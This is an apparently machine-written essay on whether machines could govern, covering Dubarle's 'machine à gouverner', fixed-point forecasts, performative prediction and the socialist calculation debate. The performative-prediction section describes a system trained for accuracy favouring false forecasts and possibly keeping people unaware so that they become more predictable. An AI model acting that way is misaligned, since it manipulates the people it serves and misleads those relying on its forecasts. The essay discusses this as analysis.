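# Could machines govern human affairs? The arguments and what they assume

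## What the question asks and what it takes for granted

Machine rule is an arrangement in which a machine's decisions bind a society and no person has to approve them. No country has it. People have argued about it since the first electronic computers. In 1948 the French Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle gave the name *machine à gouverner* ("governing machine") to a state apparatus that would compute political decisions. Since then, chatbots have stood for election and Albania has named a virtual minister. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that heads of AI companies clashed in November 2026 over whether people should willingly step aside for AI.

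A 2021 survey by IE University, cited in Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician*, found that 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with artificial intelligence. Support exceeded 75% in China but was 40% among Americans and 31% among Britons. These figures are hard to interpret because a machine could take over a politician's work in several ways, some of which would give it far more power than others.

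### Four things that "govern" can mean

Suppose a city's reservoir will run dry in two months and the rains are four months off. Somebody will have to go short.

A machine *advises* when it forecasts how fast the reservoir will fall under each of several plans and recommends one, such as a ban on watering gardens and a cut in water for factories. The council debates the plan and votes, and it may reject the recommendation.

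A machine that *administers fixed rules* acts without waiting for a vote. Suppose a council has passed an ordinance that gives every resident 80 litres of water a day and cuts factories' supply by a third once the reservoir drops below 30 per cent. The machine reads the gauges, adjusts the valves and issues the fines without an official signing each one, but the council has already chosen who gets less water.

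Now suppose the council drops the ordinance and gives the machine only the goal of getting the city through to the rains with as little harm as possible. Each morning the machine allocates the day's water, giving set amounts to the hospital and the laundries and none to the golf course. The water commissioner has until noon to cancel any order. This is *deciding with a human veto*. She approves any order she lets stand, even if she says nothing.

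If she can no longer strike orders down, the machine is *deciding without a veto*. Its orders bind everyone who drinks the water, and no official can reverse them. Only this arrangement is machine rule. It would still count as machine rule even if voters could abolish it at the next election, because until then nobody has to approve the machine's orders.

Whether a machine administers or decides depends on how much the rule leaves open. If the council writes an ordinance that sets water limits in litres and percentages, the council has decided who goes short. But if the ordinance only required the machine to "share the water fairly", the machine would make that choice, even if the council still called it administration.

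Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, borrows related terms from the debate on military drones. A robotic weapon with a human *in the loop* fires only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it selects targets and fires on its own, but a person watches and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, no one can override it. Danaher applies the same terms to tax enforcement, where software might pick people for audit only when an official asks it to, or sift data continuously and issue summonses that officials may decline to carry out, or handle everything by itself. The terms fit the drought fairly well, but they don't distinguish the machine that applies the ordinance from the machine that rules, since both leave humans out of the loop. The two machines differ in who chose which people would go short, and that matters more for politics than whether a human is in the loop.

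Danaher also separates systems whose reasoning a person can follow from systems that rely on factors too complex for people to understand. If the commissioner cannot tell why the machine has cut off the northern districts, she has little basis for deciding whether to veto the order. A city could therefore drift from a human veto to something close to machine rule without changing its law.

Governing is different from doing a piece of work. A machine might design the city's new desalination plant from start to finish without governing anyone. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this distinction in a post of 25 November 2026, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints. He complained of a "frequent conflation" between AI governing the world, which he called a terrible idea, and AI driving a car or designing a cancer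 drug, on which his views were mixed. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the AI industry finds the two questions increasingly difficult to separate. They do overlap when the work consists of decisions about people. For example, a machine that ranks households for relief on their water bills is doing a task and, to a small extent, governing those households.

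### "Could" and "should"

"Could" concerns whether any machine that people might build, not just those that exist now, would be competent to govern. Seizing power is a separate matter, since an army of robots might do that and then govern terribly. "Should" concerns legitimacy, the moral right of a ruler to make and enforce binding decisions.

A person can answer "no" to either "could" or "should" without answering "no" to the other. In the same post, Amodei doubts that autocracy yields better decisions than democracy, but says that even if it did, nobody should trade away legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He applies this "word for word" to government by AI, so his "no" to "should" does not depend on the answer to "could". The philosopher Jason Brennan takes nearly the reverse position on human rulers. In *Return of the Philosopher King?*, he accepts Plato's claim that philosopher-kings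 would rule better than a democracy, and Aristotle's that none can be found.

### Algocracy, technocracy and epistocracy

Writers on this subject use three further words, sometimes loosely.

*Technocracy* is rule by technical experts, justified by the claim that they get results. The encyclopedia entry *Technocracy* (2025) defines it as government by "purportedly objective scientific and technical principles", with experts holding ultimate authority. Angier (2013), in *The Technocratic Temptation*, connects the word with the Greek *technē*, the expertise Plato ascribed to his philosopher-kings, who supposedly know better than the people what is good for the people and how to bring it about. In the drought, a technocratic city lets its hydrologists set the rations.

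*Epistocracy* is rule by those who know more. On Brennan's definition, a regime is epistocratic to the extent that it formally distributes power by competence, skill and the good faith to use them. Power need not go to a small elite. The forms Brennan lists include restricting the vote to citizens who qualify, giving extra votes to the better informed (John Stuart Mill's scheme), choosing voters by lottery and requiring them to complete some training first, letting an expert body veto democratic laws, and giving more weight to the ballots of voters who do well on a quiz. The city might hold a referendum on rationing and weight each ballot by the voter's score on a test about the water system, even if none of the voters were hydrologists.

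*Algocracy* is rule by algorithms, in which computer systems make public decisions or tightly constrain them. In *Global Labor*, the sociologist A. Aneesh compares algocracy, which organises people through programming code, with the older systems of bureaucracy, which uses legal rules, and the market, which uses prices. Danaher uses the word neutrally for a system in which algorithms collect and arrange the data for decisions, and so shape what the humans in the system can do. He expressly excludes computers that seize power for their own ends. Lechterman uses it in a much stronger sense. His "algocrat" is an autonomous system that governs by its own judgments about justice and the common good, and treats citizens' preferences as evidence that it may set aside. The broad definition given first covers both, so the software that enforces the water ordinance is already algocratic, and machine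 rule is the extreme case.

The terms overlap because they describe different features of a government. A city could put hydrologists in charge, choose them by examination, and have them work through software that gives them only two options. Its government would be a technocracy, an epistocracy and an algocracy at once. Machine rule also shares a justification with epistocracy. As Danaher points out, people may favour algorithmic systems because they believe such systems have better access to the right outcomes, and epistocrats favour knowledgeable voters for the same reason.

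### The argument for machine rule

The argument for epistocracy is therefore a good model. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets it out in numbered steps: political questions have true answers; only a small elite knows them; if there are such truths, those who know them should rule; so the elite should rule. The numbering makes it easy to see which step each critic rejects. Some democrats deny that political questions have true answers and treat the questions as matters of preference. Others hold that knowledge of the answers is evenly spread. The philosopher David Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and attacks the step from knowing to ruling.

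A machine raises doubts that a human expert does not, such as whether it is really the one deciding. The argument for machine rule therefore needs more steps than the argument for rule by human experts, and in full it has seven premises.

1. *Prediction.* It is possible to foresee the effects of measures on people well enough to choose among them. Somebody can tell, before the order goes out, whether a higher price for water will make people save it or make them drill illegal wells.
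2. *Knowledge.* One system can gather the facts that governing requires, including those that only a plumber or a dialysis nurse happens to know.
3. *Aims.* A society can state what it wants as a goal. "As little harm as possible" has to become something definite enough for a machine to pursue, with lost jobs and dead orchards somehow on the same scale.
4. *Judgment.* A machine can decide as well as the best human rulers, in the drought that nobody planned for as well as in the ordinary one.
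5. *Independence.* The machine would rule, and not those who build or own it. If the contractor who maintains the software can quietly spare his own district, the contractor rules.
6. *Title.* Deciding better gives a right to rule.
7. *No loss.* People lose nothing important when something else rules them well.

Premises 1 to 5 are about whether a machine could govern. Together they imply that it could do so as well as the best people do, and that the machine itself would be governing. Premises 6 and 7 are about whether it should, and adding them leads to the conclusion that a society able to have such a machine ought to let it rule. The "better" in premise 6 comes from premise 4, because a machine that matches the best human rulers does better than the rulers most places get. Premises 6 and 7 are separate because a ruler with every right to rule might still deprive people of something, such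 as the habit of settling their own disputes.

If one premise is false, the argument fails, though its conclusion might still be true for another reason. The argument also has weaker versions. Brennan thinks the choice between epistocracy and democracy depends on how each would perform in the real world, flaws included. An advocate of machines could likewise drop the comparison with the best rulers and claim only that the machine would govern better than the city's current council.

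The actual proposals that Lechterman surveys depend on different premises. Supporters of chatbot candidates point out that software does not tire and is hard to bribe. Lechterman replies that they underestimate the job, which includes bargaining with other officials, managing staff and meeting the people a law will affect. This dispute is about premise 4. In the "data democracy" that the writer Jamie Susskind imagines, a central system infers what citizens want from their travel, purchases and online activity, and supplements or replaces voting. Lechterman argues that this assumes people have their preferences before they take part in politics and reveal them in what they do, so the proposal depends mainly on premise 3. The algocrat assumes that politics can do without human agency, which is a version of premise 7.

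### Two complaints about the question itself

Someone who rejects a premise can answer the question with a "no". Other critics refuse to answer because they think both "yes" and "no" accept a claim they dispute. Philosophers of language call such a claim a presupposition.

A *presupposition* is something that a speaker takes for granted in saying or asking something else. According to a definition by Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. For example, asking who was President of the USA in 1978 presupposes that the country had exactly one President that year. A reply that denies the presupposition is called a "corrective answer", and most theorists do not count it as a direct answer.

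One way to identify a sentence's presuppositions is to deny the sentence or turn it into a question, since presuppositions usually survive both changes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), "It's the knave that stole the tarts", "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" all take for granted that somebody stole the tarts. Only the first implies that the knave broke the law. Similarly, people who say "Machines could govern this city" and people who say "Machines could not govern this city" ordinarily both assume that governing is something a machine might succeed or fail at. A critic who rejects that assumption will be unhappy with either sentence. *Rejecting the Question* (Rosa, 2025) describes this attitude as proceeding as though a question had no true answer, which a person can do even when the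 question seems to allow only "yes" or "no".

Whether such a critic should just say "no" depends on an old dispute. Bertrand Russell counted "The King of France is bald" as false because there is no such king, so on his approach the critic may answer "no". P. F. Strawson held that the sentence is neither true nor false, which means the critic should decline to answer. The choice between these views makes little difference to testing the argument, as long as the critic can say what the mistake is. Critics repeatedly point to two possible mistakes.

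The first complaint is that the question misdescribes machines. On this view, a machine is an artefact that people design, own and run. Its output settles how much water the laundries get, but "the machine decided" is a loose way of talking, like saying that a thermostat wants the room warmer. The question is then really whether some people could govern others by means of machines. This complaint attacks premise 5 directly. It also attacks premise 4, since a thing that does not decide cannot decide well, and it casts doubt on premise 6, because a right to rule needs somebody to hold it. The same thought can also count against opponents of algocracy. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opaque government is illegitimate because it results in violations of public rights and obligations, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those constraints in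 the relevant sense. If so, standards of legitimacy made for human rulers do not apply to algorithms with quite the same force.

The second complaint is that the question misdescribes wise decision-making. Premises 1 to 4 treat governing as solving a problem that somebody has already set, by forecasting the effects, collecting the facts, fixing the goal and picking the best option. Critics reply that most of the wisdom lies in what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it. Lechterman notes that many philosophers since Plato have regarded politics as an intricate art that takes negotiation and exceptional moral judgment as well as a grasp of procedure. A wise water commissioner might sense that the northern districts will not tolerate being cut off first for a third summer, and she might find out what the city's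 residents want only by arguing with them. The complaint applies most strongly to premise 3, because people cannot state in advance the aims they form while deciding, and to premise 4. It applies to premises 1 and 2 insofar as they reduce governing to forecasts and data.

One can accept either complaint without the other. A person might believe that machines are genuine agents but that governing is not calculation, or that governing is calculation but machines are only the tools people do it with. Both complaints challenge premise 4, for different reasons. Neither challenges premise 7, because someone could find the question well put, agree that a machine could govern wisely, and still not want to live under its rule.

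## Can the effects of government be calculated?

In the article that introduced the *machine à gouverner*, published in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, Dubarle examined premise 1, that somebody can foresee the effects of measures well enough to choose among them. Dubarle, a theologian with a keen interest in logic, was reviewing *Cybernetics*, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener presented a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. The book had come out, in English, only on 22 October. Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner* that *Time* covered the book one day before Dubarle did, and that hardly any machine then running would count as a computer today.

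### From anti-aircraft guns to government

The article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints in French, starts with the calculating machines that Americans had built over the previous ten years. One machine could calculate the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to land, while a skilled human needed at least two days. Dubarle then lists other machines, some in use and some only planned, for reading print aloud to the blind, compiling bibliographies, running a postal cheque office or playing chess. All of them gather data, work through a set problem and produce a solution, and some also carry the solution out. He observes that their output can be a decision as easily as a piece of knowledge.

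He next imagines such a machine applied to a whole society. It would collect information on production and markets, then use people's average psychology and the measures available at that moment to calculate how the situation was most likely to develop. Eventually a state apparatus might cover the entire system of political decisions. Wiener (1950) quoted this passage in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in an English version that obscures an important step. The French phrase refers to measures that one can take, which most naturally means policies, but Wiener's version refers to quantities that one can measure. The machine compares policies on the French reading, as premise 1 requires, but only forecasts on Wiener's.

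Dubarle granted that human affairs are not as exact as the numbers in a calculation, so the machine would have to work with probabilities. He thought gunnery had already shown this was possible. The predictor on an anti-aircraft battery uses the type of aircraft, its course so far and the fact that the pilot knows he is under fire to compute where the aircraft will most probably be a moment later. So in theory, a machine could predict the actions even of someone trying to avoid being hit.

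This example proves less than Dubarle wanted. The pilot knows about the guns, but he never sees the predictor's answer. If the battery radioed him where it was about to fire, he would fly somewhere else. His aircraft also limits how sharply he can turn. A government usually has to announce its measures to the people they affect, and those people have many more ways to respond than a pilot does.

### The state as the best player

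Dubarle used John von Neumann's theory of games, the mathematics of situations in which each player's best move depends on what the others do, to get from predicting to deciding. A chess machine can find the most favourable move, at least within limits. Dubarle argued that governing resembles one of von Neumann's games, although it has many players and incomplete rules. The governing machine would make the state the shrewdest player in every particular contest and the only one able to coordinate them all. By playing the game, and without any violence from outside it, the state could then leave anyone else a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan.

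Dubarle gave no figures, but a small game with invented payoffs shows how the offer works. Suppose a laundry in the drought city can either keep to its planned water ration or borrow money to buy water privately and take its rivals' customers. The state can leave the rivals' rations as planned or raise them. If it raises them, the rivals keep their customers, and the laundry cannot repay its loan if it borrowed. In each cell, the first number is the laundry's payoff and the second is the state's.

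| | State leaves rivals' rations alone | State raises rivals' rations |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry follows the plan | 3, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Laundry buys private water | 6, 1 | 0, 2 |

If the laundry follows the plan, the state does best to leave the rations alone, because it gets 5 rather than 3. If the laundry buys private water, the state does best to raise the rivals' rations, because it gets 2 rather than 1. The laundry's owner can work out that she will get 3 if she follows the plan and 0 if she buys private water, so she follows the plan. The state never has to make a threat that it would be reluctant to carry out.

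This depends on the state seeing her move in time. Suppose it detects the purchase with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the rations alone. Buying water then brings the laundry 6(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 3 whenever *q* is below one half. With these payoffs, the offer fails if the state misses the purchase more often than it detects it. Dubarle's all-powerful player therefore needs the prediction premise to be true already.

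### Dubarle's objection to his own machine

Dubarle did not expect the governing machine in the very near future. One reason was the large volume of information it would have to collect, a difficulty familiar from economic planning. He gave more weight to a second reason, that predictions about people would not stay stable. Unlike chess, which has fixed rules, the human game has rules that nobody has fully defined and that change during play, depending on the situations the game produces and how the players react to each result. He wondered whether this would make the mechanical manipulation of human affairs radically fruitless.

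Dubarle's example was the American presidential election of the previous month, which Harry Truman won although George Gallup's polls had pointed to his defeat. The election is weak evidence for Dubarle's claim. A poll can miss because the pollster questioned the wrong mix of people, because voters made up their minds late, or because they reacted to the polls themselves, and no one can tell from the result alone which of these happened. Only the last two fit his account of rules that change during play. Dubarle himself wrote only that the case seemed a fairly good example.

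As far as Dubarle could judge, only two conditions could make prediction stable. In one, most players remain unaware enough of the game for informed players to exploit them, perhaps with some apparatus for keeping them unaware. The laundry's owner would then act as the state's figures predicted because she did not know the figures existed. In the other, people are willing to leave matters to one or a few leaders, whom they privilege arbitrarily to keep the game steady. He called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics, and he feared a world state in which "statistical happiness" for the masses required deliberate injustice.

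Wiener thought the machine itself was too crude to take over, and replied that the danger lay in the people who might use it. Dubarle soon became calmer too. According to Triclot, Dubarle wrote in the journal *Esprit* in 1950 that the resources for scientifically effective government barely existed yet and that there was time to think about them.

Dubarle invoked mathematics but did not prove that his two conditions were the only ones. Six years after his article, two papers used a theorem from topology to argue that a forecast can come true even when the people it concerns read it and react against it.

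### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Before the computer was invented, Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with von Neumann, argued in his 1928 thesis that any economic forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that altered the outcome, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Such forecasts can fulfil or defeat themselves. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, gives the examples of bank runs and traffic jams. If depositors expect a run, they have a reason to withdraw their money, which brings the run about. If drivers expect a jam on one road, they take another, and the jam may never form. He calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits".

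The two papers appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity, which depends partly on the price that suppliers expect. Herbert Simon, a social scientist who later became a pioneer of artificial intelligence, studied how polls affect elections. All three asked whether a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction before publishing a forecast.

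Suppose a city is to vote on a plan for water rationing, and 60% of those voting will support it if nobody publishes a forecast. A forecast of success makes some supporters feel safe enough to stay at home. If the published share is *p*, the actual share is

R(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.2*p*.

If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60%, the result is 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48, or 48%. Her forecast is wrong, and publishing it has also defeated the plan. To be right, she needs to publish a forecast *p* that equals the result after publication, so *p* = 0.6 − 0.2*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5, or 50%.

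Mathematicians call such a number a *fixed point*. As Palacio-Vera explains, both papers showed that one must exist if the outcome stays within bounds and responds continuously, without jumps, to the forecast. For a single vote, a forecast of 0% cannot be too high and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low, so if the response has no jumps, some forecast from 0% to 100% must be exactly right. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to many quantities at once.

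This undermines Dubarle's claim that only ignorance or deference could make prediction stable. The voters in the example read the forecast, and some act in a way that works against it, yet it comes true. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of *private* prediction, working out what would happen if nobody published a forecast.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because a fixed point can exist without anyone being able to find it. The pollster has to know R, which depends partly on how far people will believe her. If only half as many supporters react, then R(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.1*p* and the correct forecast rises from 50% to about 54.5%. Palacio-Vera considers these requirements so strict that public forecasters may never learn the right number.

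Trial and error can sometimes make up for not knowing R, but it requires holding the same vote several times, which no city does. Suppose a city did, and the pollster always published the last result. Starting from 60%, she would get 48%, then 50.4%, then 49.92%, with each error a fifth the size of the one before. But if voters reacted five times as strongly, so that R(*p*) = 1 − *p*, the results would swing between 40% and 60% forever, even though 50% would still be a fixed point.

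There can also be more than one fixed point. If a bank's depositors each withdraw their money when they expect most others to, a forecast of calm and a forecast of collapse will each come true if depositors believe it. The forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy, so a central bank that publishes a forecast depositors believe has in effect decided whether their bank collapses.

Correct forecasts also change what happens. In the rationing vote, the accurate forecast of 50% reduced support by ten points, and the plan lost its majority.

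*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) claims to refute Simon's use of the theorem. One objection to using it is that votes come in whole numbers, so the response cannot be continuous. This hardly matters in a large electorate if people react gradually, because the best forecast would miss by only about one vote. Jumps matter much more when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose the council rations water whenever the published chance of a shortage is above 50%. The chance is 10% with rationing and 90% without it. Any forecast of 50% or less then produces a 90% chance, and any higher forecast produces a 10% chance, so no single published number can be right.

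### Correct forecasts and useful ones

Computer scientists now study the same problem under the name *performative prediction*, because machine-learning models often affect the people whose behaviour they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two properties one might want in such a model. A model is *stable* if it best predicts the data that its own use generates, so that retraining it on those data would change nothing. It is *optimal* if no other model, if used instead, would predict the resulting data with less error.

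Repeated retraining provably leads to a stable model under two conditions. The measure of error must be smooth and strongly curved, like a bowl with one lowest point, and a small change in the model must cause a small enough change in people's behaviour. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. Likewise, the repeated votes converged when voters reacted mildly and swung back and forth when they reacted strongly.

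The paper uses a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be optimal. The same algebra fits a bank that lends to two equally large groups. If the bank forecast a 50% risk for everyone, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would default. But the bank charges higher interest to people it considers riskier, which makes them more likely to default. For every five points the forecast rises above 50%, the first group's default rate rises by one point. The second group's rate falls by one point for every five points its forecast drops below 50%. The stable forecast for the first group is 75%, and 75% do default. A forecast of 83.3% has a smaller average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), even though only 76.7% then default. The exaggerated forecast pushes the default rate further from 50%, and outcomes are easier to predict when their rate is far from 50%.

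Training a system for accuracy can therefore favour a false forecast over a true one. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that a forecaster gains points both by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable. This is a serious worry for a ruling machine, because it would have far stronger ways to make people predictable than setting interest rates. Dubarle feared that an apparatus to keep the masses unaware would be built on purpose, but a machine trained only to reduce its errors might come to favour something similar without anyone intending it.

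Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, goes further than the 1954 papers. He drops the requirement of continuity and shows how to find the forecasts efficiently. His standard is *calibration*, which means that events given a 70% chance should happen 70% of the time. He proves that a forecaster can always get as close to this as desired, though it may require choosing between forecasts at random.

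In the rationing example, the forecaster could toss a coin each year to decide whether to publish 50% or slightly more. The council would then ration water in half the years. Shortages would come in 90% of the years without rationing and 10% of the years with it, so half of all years would have a shortage. The forecasts would be perfectly calibrated when rounded to the nearest per cent. If she published 51% every year instead, she would be wrong by 41 points, but the city would run short in only one year in ten.

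Perdomo makes a similar point about accuracy with an example in which an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely when it is higher. Random forecasts close to 50% are calibrated, but they explain none of the variation in what happens, and their average squared error of about 0.25 is the worst possible. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen only one time in a hundred, reducing the average squared error to about 0.01.

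His method also bears on Dubarle's complaint that the rules change during play. The algorithms behind it correct each new forecast using past errors in similar cases. Their average error shrinks towards zero even against an opponent who sees every forecast before choosing the outcome. Changing rules therefore don't make calibration impossible, but they can make it worthless, because such an opponent can keep the forecasts near 50% indefinitely. To turn the results into a predictor for future use, Perdomo has to assume that people's response to a given forecast stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues made the same assumption in 2020, but Dubarle denied it.

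The guarantee also needs many similar cases. The error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many cases. A city sends out thousands of water bills every month but may face only one severe drought in twenty years. Whole economies may be even harder to predict. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) continues Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of exchange under uncertainty. It finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

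### Learning how people will react

Whether these difficulties matter in practice depends on how strongly people respond to forecasts, which cannot be worked out mathematically. The figure of 0.2 in the rationing vote was an assumption. In real elections, a forecast might also attract voters to the leading side (the *bandwagon* effect) or to the trailing side (the *underdog* effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies disagree about how strong each effect is. A forecaster relying on those studies might not know whether to raise or lower her forecast.

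Watching people react may work better than predicting their reaction in advance. Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod (2009), in *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market*, analysed data from an experimental music market in which people influenced one another's choices. Such influence makes the winners harder to predict beforehand, but Colbaugh and colleagues argue that it can also make them easier to predict very early on. They built algorithms that estimated final market shares from early data. A city could similarly impose a hosepipe ban and adjust it after studying the first week's meter readings. However, choosing songs is very different from obeying a rationing order, and some measures cause harm before any data arrive, as when a rumour that the city will cap bank withdrawals empties its banks in an afternoon.

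A government could also try a measure on simulated citizens, using AI models that answer as people of different ages, incomes and opinions might. If the simulation worked, it could supply the response curve that the theorems of 1954 assume. To test it, researchers would need to record its predictions before a real announcement and compare them with what people did afterwards. Matching old survey answers would not be enough, because the people who gave them had not yet heard about the measure. The models would also need roughly the same information as real citizens, including the fact that a machine had simulated those citizens.

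Premise 1 requires only forecasts that are good enough to choose by. If cutting the factories' supply would get the city through to the rains under every plausible reaction, and a garden ban would fail under all of them, the council can choose without knowing which reaction will occur. The premise is most plausible for measures like a water tariff, which a government can repeat, adjust and observe across thousands of households. It is least plausible for one-off decisions whose outcomes depend on what people expect one another to do, such as closing a bank or cutting off a restless district. A machine that ruled would have to make both kinds of decision, and neither the fixed-point theorem nor its modern extensions show that it could predict the outcomes of the second kind well enough.

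## Can one system know enough to govern?

A machine that could foresee how people would react to a water ration would still need to know which mains leak, which laundries could reuse their rinse water and which patients have a dialysis machine at home. Premise 2 holds that one system can gather all such facts. Economists have argued over a version of this premise for a century in the *socialist calculation debate*, about whether a central authority could run an economy without markets. Governing involves more than planning an economy, but the two sides worked out in unusual detail what a planner would have to know.

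### Prices that nobody has formed

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He considered a society in which the community owns every factory, mine and machine. People there might still trade consumer goods and even use money. If they swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, the administration could see how they valued each. But no one would buy or sell coal mines or blast furnaces, so these would have no prices.

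Mises's example was a proposed railway that would make some goods cheaper to transport but would take labour, iron, coal and machines to build. The administration could calculate whether the saving exceeded the cost only if it had prices, because hours of labour and tonnes of iron cannot be added together. He made exceptions for a household small enough for one person to oversee and, purely in theory, for an economy that took over the arrangements of an earlier market and then never changed.

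Some socialists proposed to count everything in hours of labour. Mises replied with an example of two goods, P and Q. P takes eight hours of work and two units of a raw material, and Q takes nine hours and one unit. If each unit of the material takes an hour to produce, both goods count as ten hours of labour. But P uses twice as much of the material, so if the material is scarce, making P leaves less of it for other uses, and the count in hours misses this difference.

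Mises allowed that the administration might value a means of production by working out what people would lose without it, but he denied that it could turn the answer into a money price. In 1939 the Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published an early form of *linear programming*, a method that does almost exactly this. Suppose a city has 100 kilolitres of water and 60 hours of labour. A load of laundry takes two kilolitres and one hour, and people pay 5 for it. A batch of bread takes one kilolitre and one hour, and people pay 4. The most valuable plan is 40 loads and 20 batches, worth 280. With one more kilolitre, the best plan is 41 loads and 19 batches, worth 281, so the extra kilolitre is worth 1. By the same method, an extra hour of labour is worth 3.

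Economists call these values *shadow prices*. They are measured in money even though nobody has bought or sold any water, so Mises's argument fails against a planner who already knows every recipe, every stock and what consumers will pay. This does not show that a planner could know all of that.

### A board that sets prices by trial and error

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Mises in an essay published in 1936 and 1937. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that a set of simultaneous equations could describe the right prices for a socialist economy. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could in practice solve thousands of equations at once. Lange proposed that a planning board instead announce a price, raise it whenever buyers wanted more than producers supplied, and lower it whenever they wanted less.

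Suppose that at a price *p*, buyers want 100 − 2*p* tonnes of steel and producers supply 3*p* tonnes. The board starts at a price of 10 and changes it by a tenth of the excess demand.

| Price | Demand | Supply | Excess demand | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 30 | 50 | +5 |
| 15 | 70 | 45 | 25 | +2.5 |
| 17.5 | 65 | 52.5 | 12.5 | +1.25 |
| 18.75 | 62.5 | 56.25 | 6.25 | +0.625 |

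Each step halves the distance to 20, the price at which buyers want 60 tonnes and producers supply 60. The board doesn't need to know either formula, only how many orders go unfilled. But it has to choose a sensible step size. If it changed the price by half the excess demand, the price would jump from 10 to 35 and then fall to −2.5. Lange later acknowledged that his essay had assumed the process would converge.

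By the time he wrote *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange thought the procedure was out of date. His answer to Hayek and Robbins was now "so what's the trouble?", since an electronic computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a pre-electronic computing device, and a poor one. It works slowly, it can swing back and forth or never settle, and its price changes make some people richer and others poorer during the search. A computer can avoid those gains and losses because it can search before anyone pays anything.

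Lange thought computers had limits. He allowed that some economies might have too many commodities for any machine, and he wanted the actual market for consumer goods to confirm the computer's forecasts. He also thought current prices were a bad guide to long-term investment, because investment changes what people want. For example, nobody demanded television sets before there was a television industry. For such decisions he recommended calculating future shadow prices, which he thought the market had never been able to do.

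Lange did not mention that the fast version needs more information at the start. His original board could learn about steel by watching orders pile up, but the computer can't start until somebody has given it 100 − 2*p* and 3*p*, or data from which to estimate them.

### Knowledge that is not in the equations

Hayek had moved to this objection more than twenty years earlier, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He granted that if one mind had all the relevant information, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. But he argued that nobody ever has it, because the facts exist as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by separate people.

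He was thinking mainly of knowledge of what he called the particular circumstances of time and place, rather than scientific knowledge, which a body of experts might well collect. One person knows that a machine is standing idle, another that a warehouse has surplus stock. A shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty. Such facts may be useful for only a few days. They are also lost in statistics, because a statistician has to combine items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision.

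Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it. Few of them know about the mine, and they can respond to the price without knowing whether supply has fallen or somebody has found a new use for tin.

Hayek's argument depends heavily on change, because he held that economic problems arise only when circumstances do not stay as people expected. Suppose the demand for steel in Lange's example grew by five tonnes every round, so the right price rose by 1 each time. The board corrects half of its error per round, so its price would end up 2 too low every round, leaving ten tonnes of orders unfilled. A faster computer would reduce this lag only if news of the orders also arrived faster.

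Local knowledge is sometimes also *tacit*, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words. Hayek did not use that term in 1945. A plumber may hear that a valve is about to fail but be unable to describe what she heard. She couldn't report this knowledge on a planning board's questionnaire, even if she wanted to.

Some of the knowledge does not exist until people trade. Hayek developed this point in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. If the city asks the owner of a laundry how much water she would buy at double the price, she can only guess. If it charges her double, she may find within a month that she can reuse water from the last rinse of one load for the first wash of the next. The city could not have learned her part of the demand formula by asking her beforehand, because she did not know it yet.

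This counts heavily against Lange's computer and much less against his original board, which would also charge buyers real prices. Hayek objected to the board for a different reason. According to the introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, he asked in 1940 what would motivate the managers of state enterprises and stop them from cheating. A private owner who finds a cheaper way to wash shirts keeps the savings, but a state manager who does the same may only get a smaller budget.

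Hayek compared how fully two arrangements use existing knowledge, so his argument leaves open how well either would do in absolute terms. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that central planning is impossible in principle.

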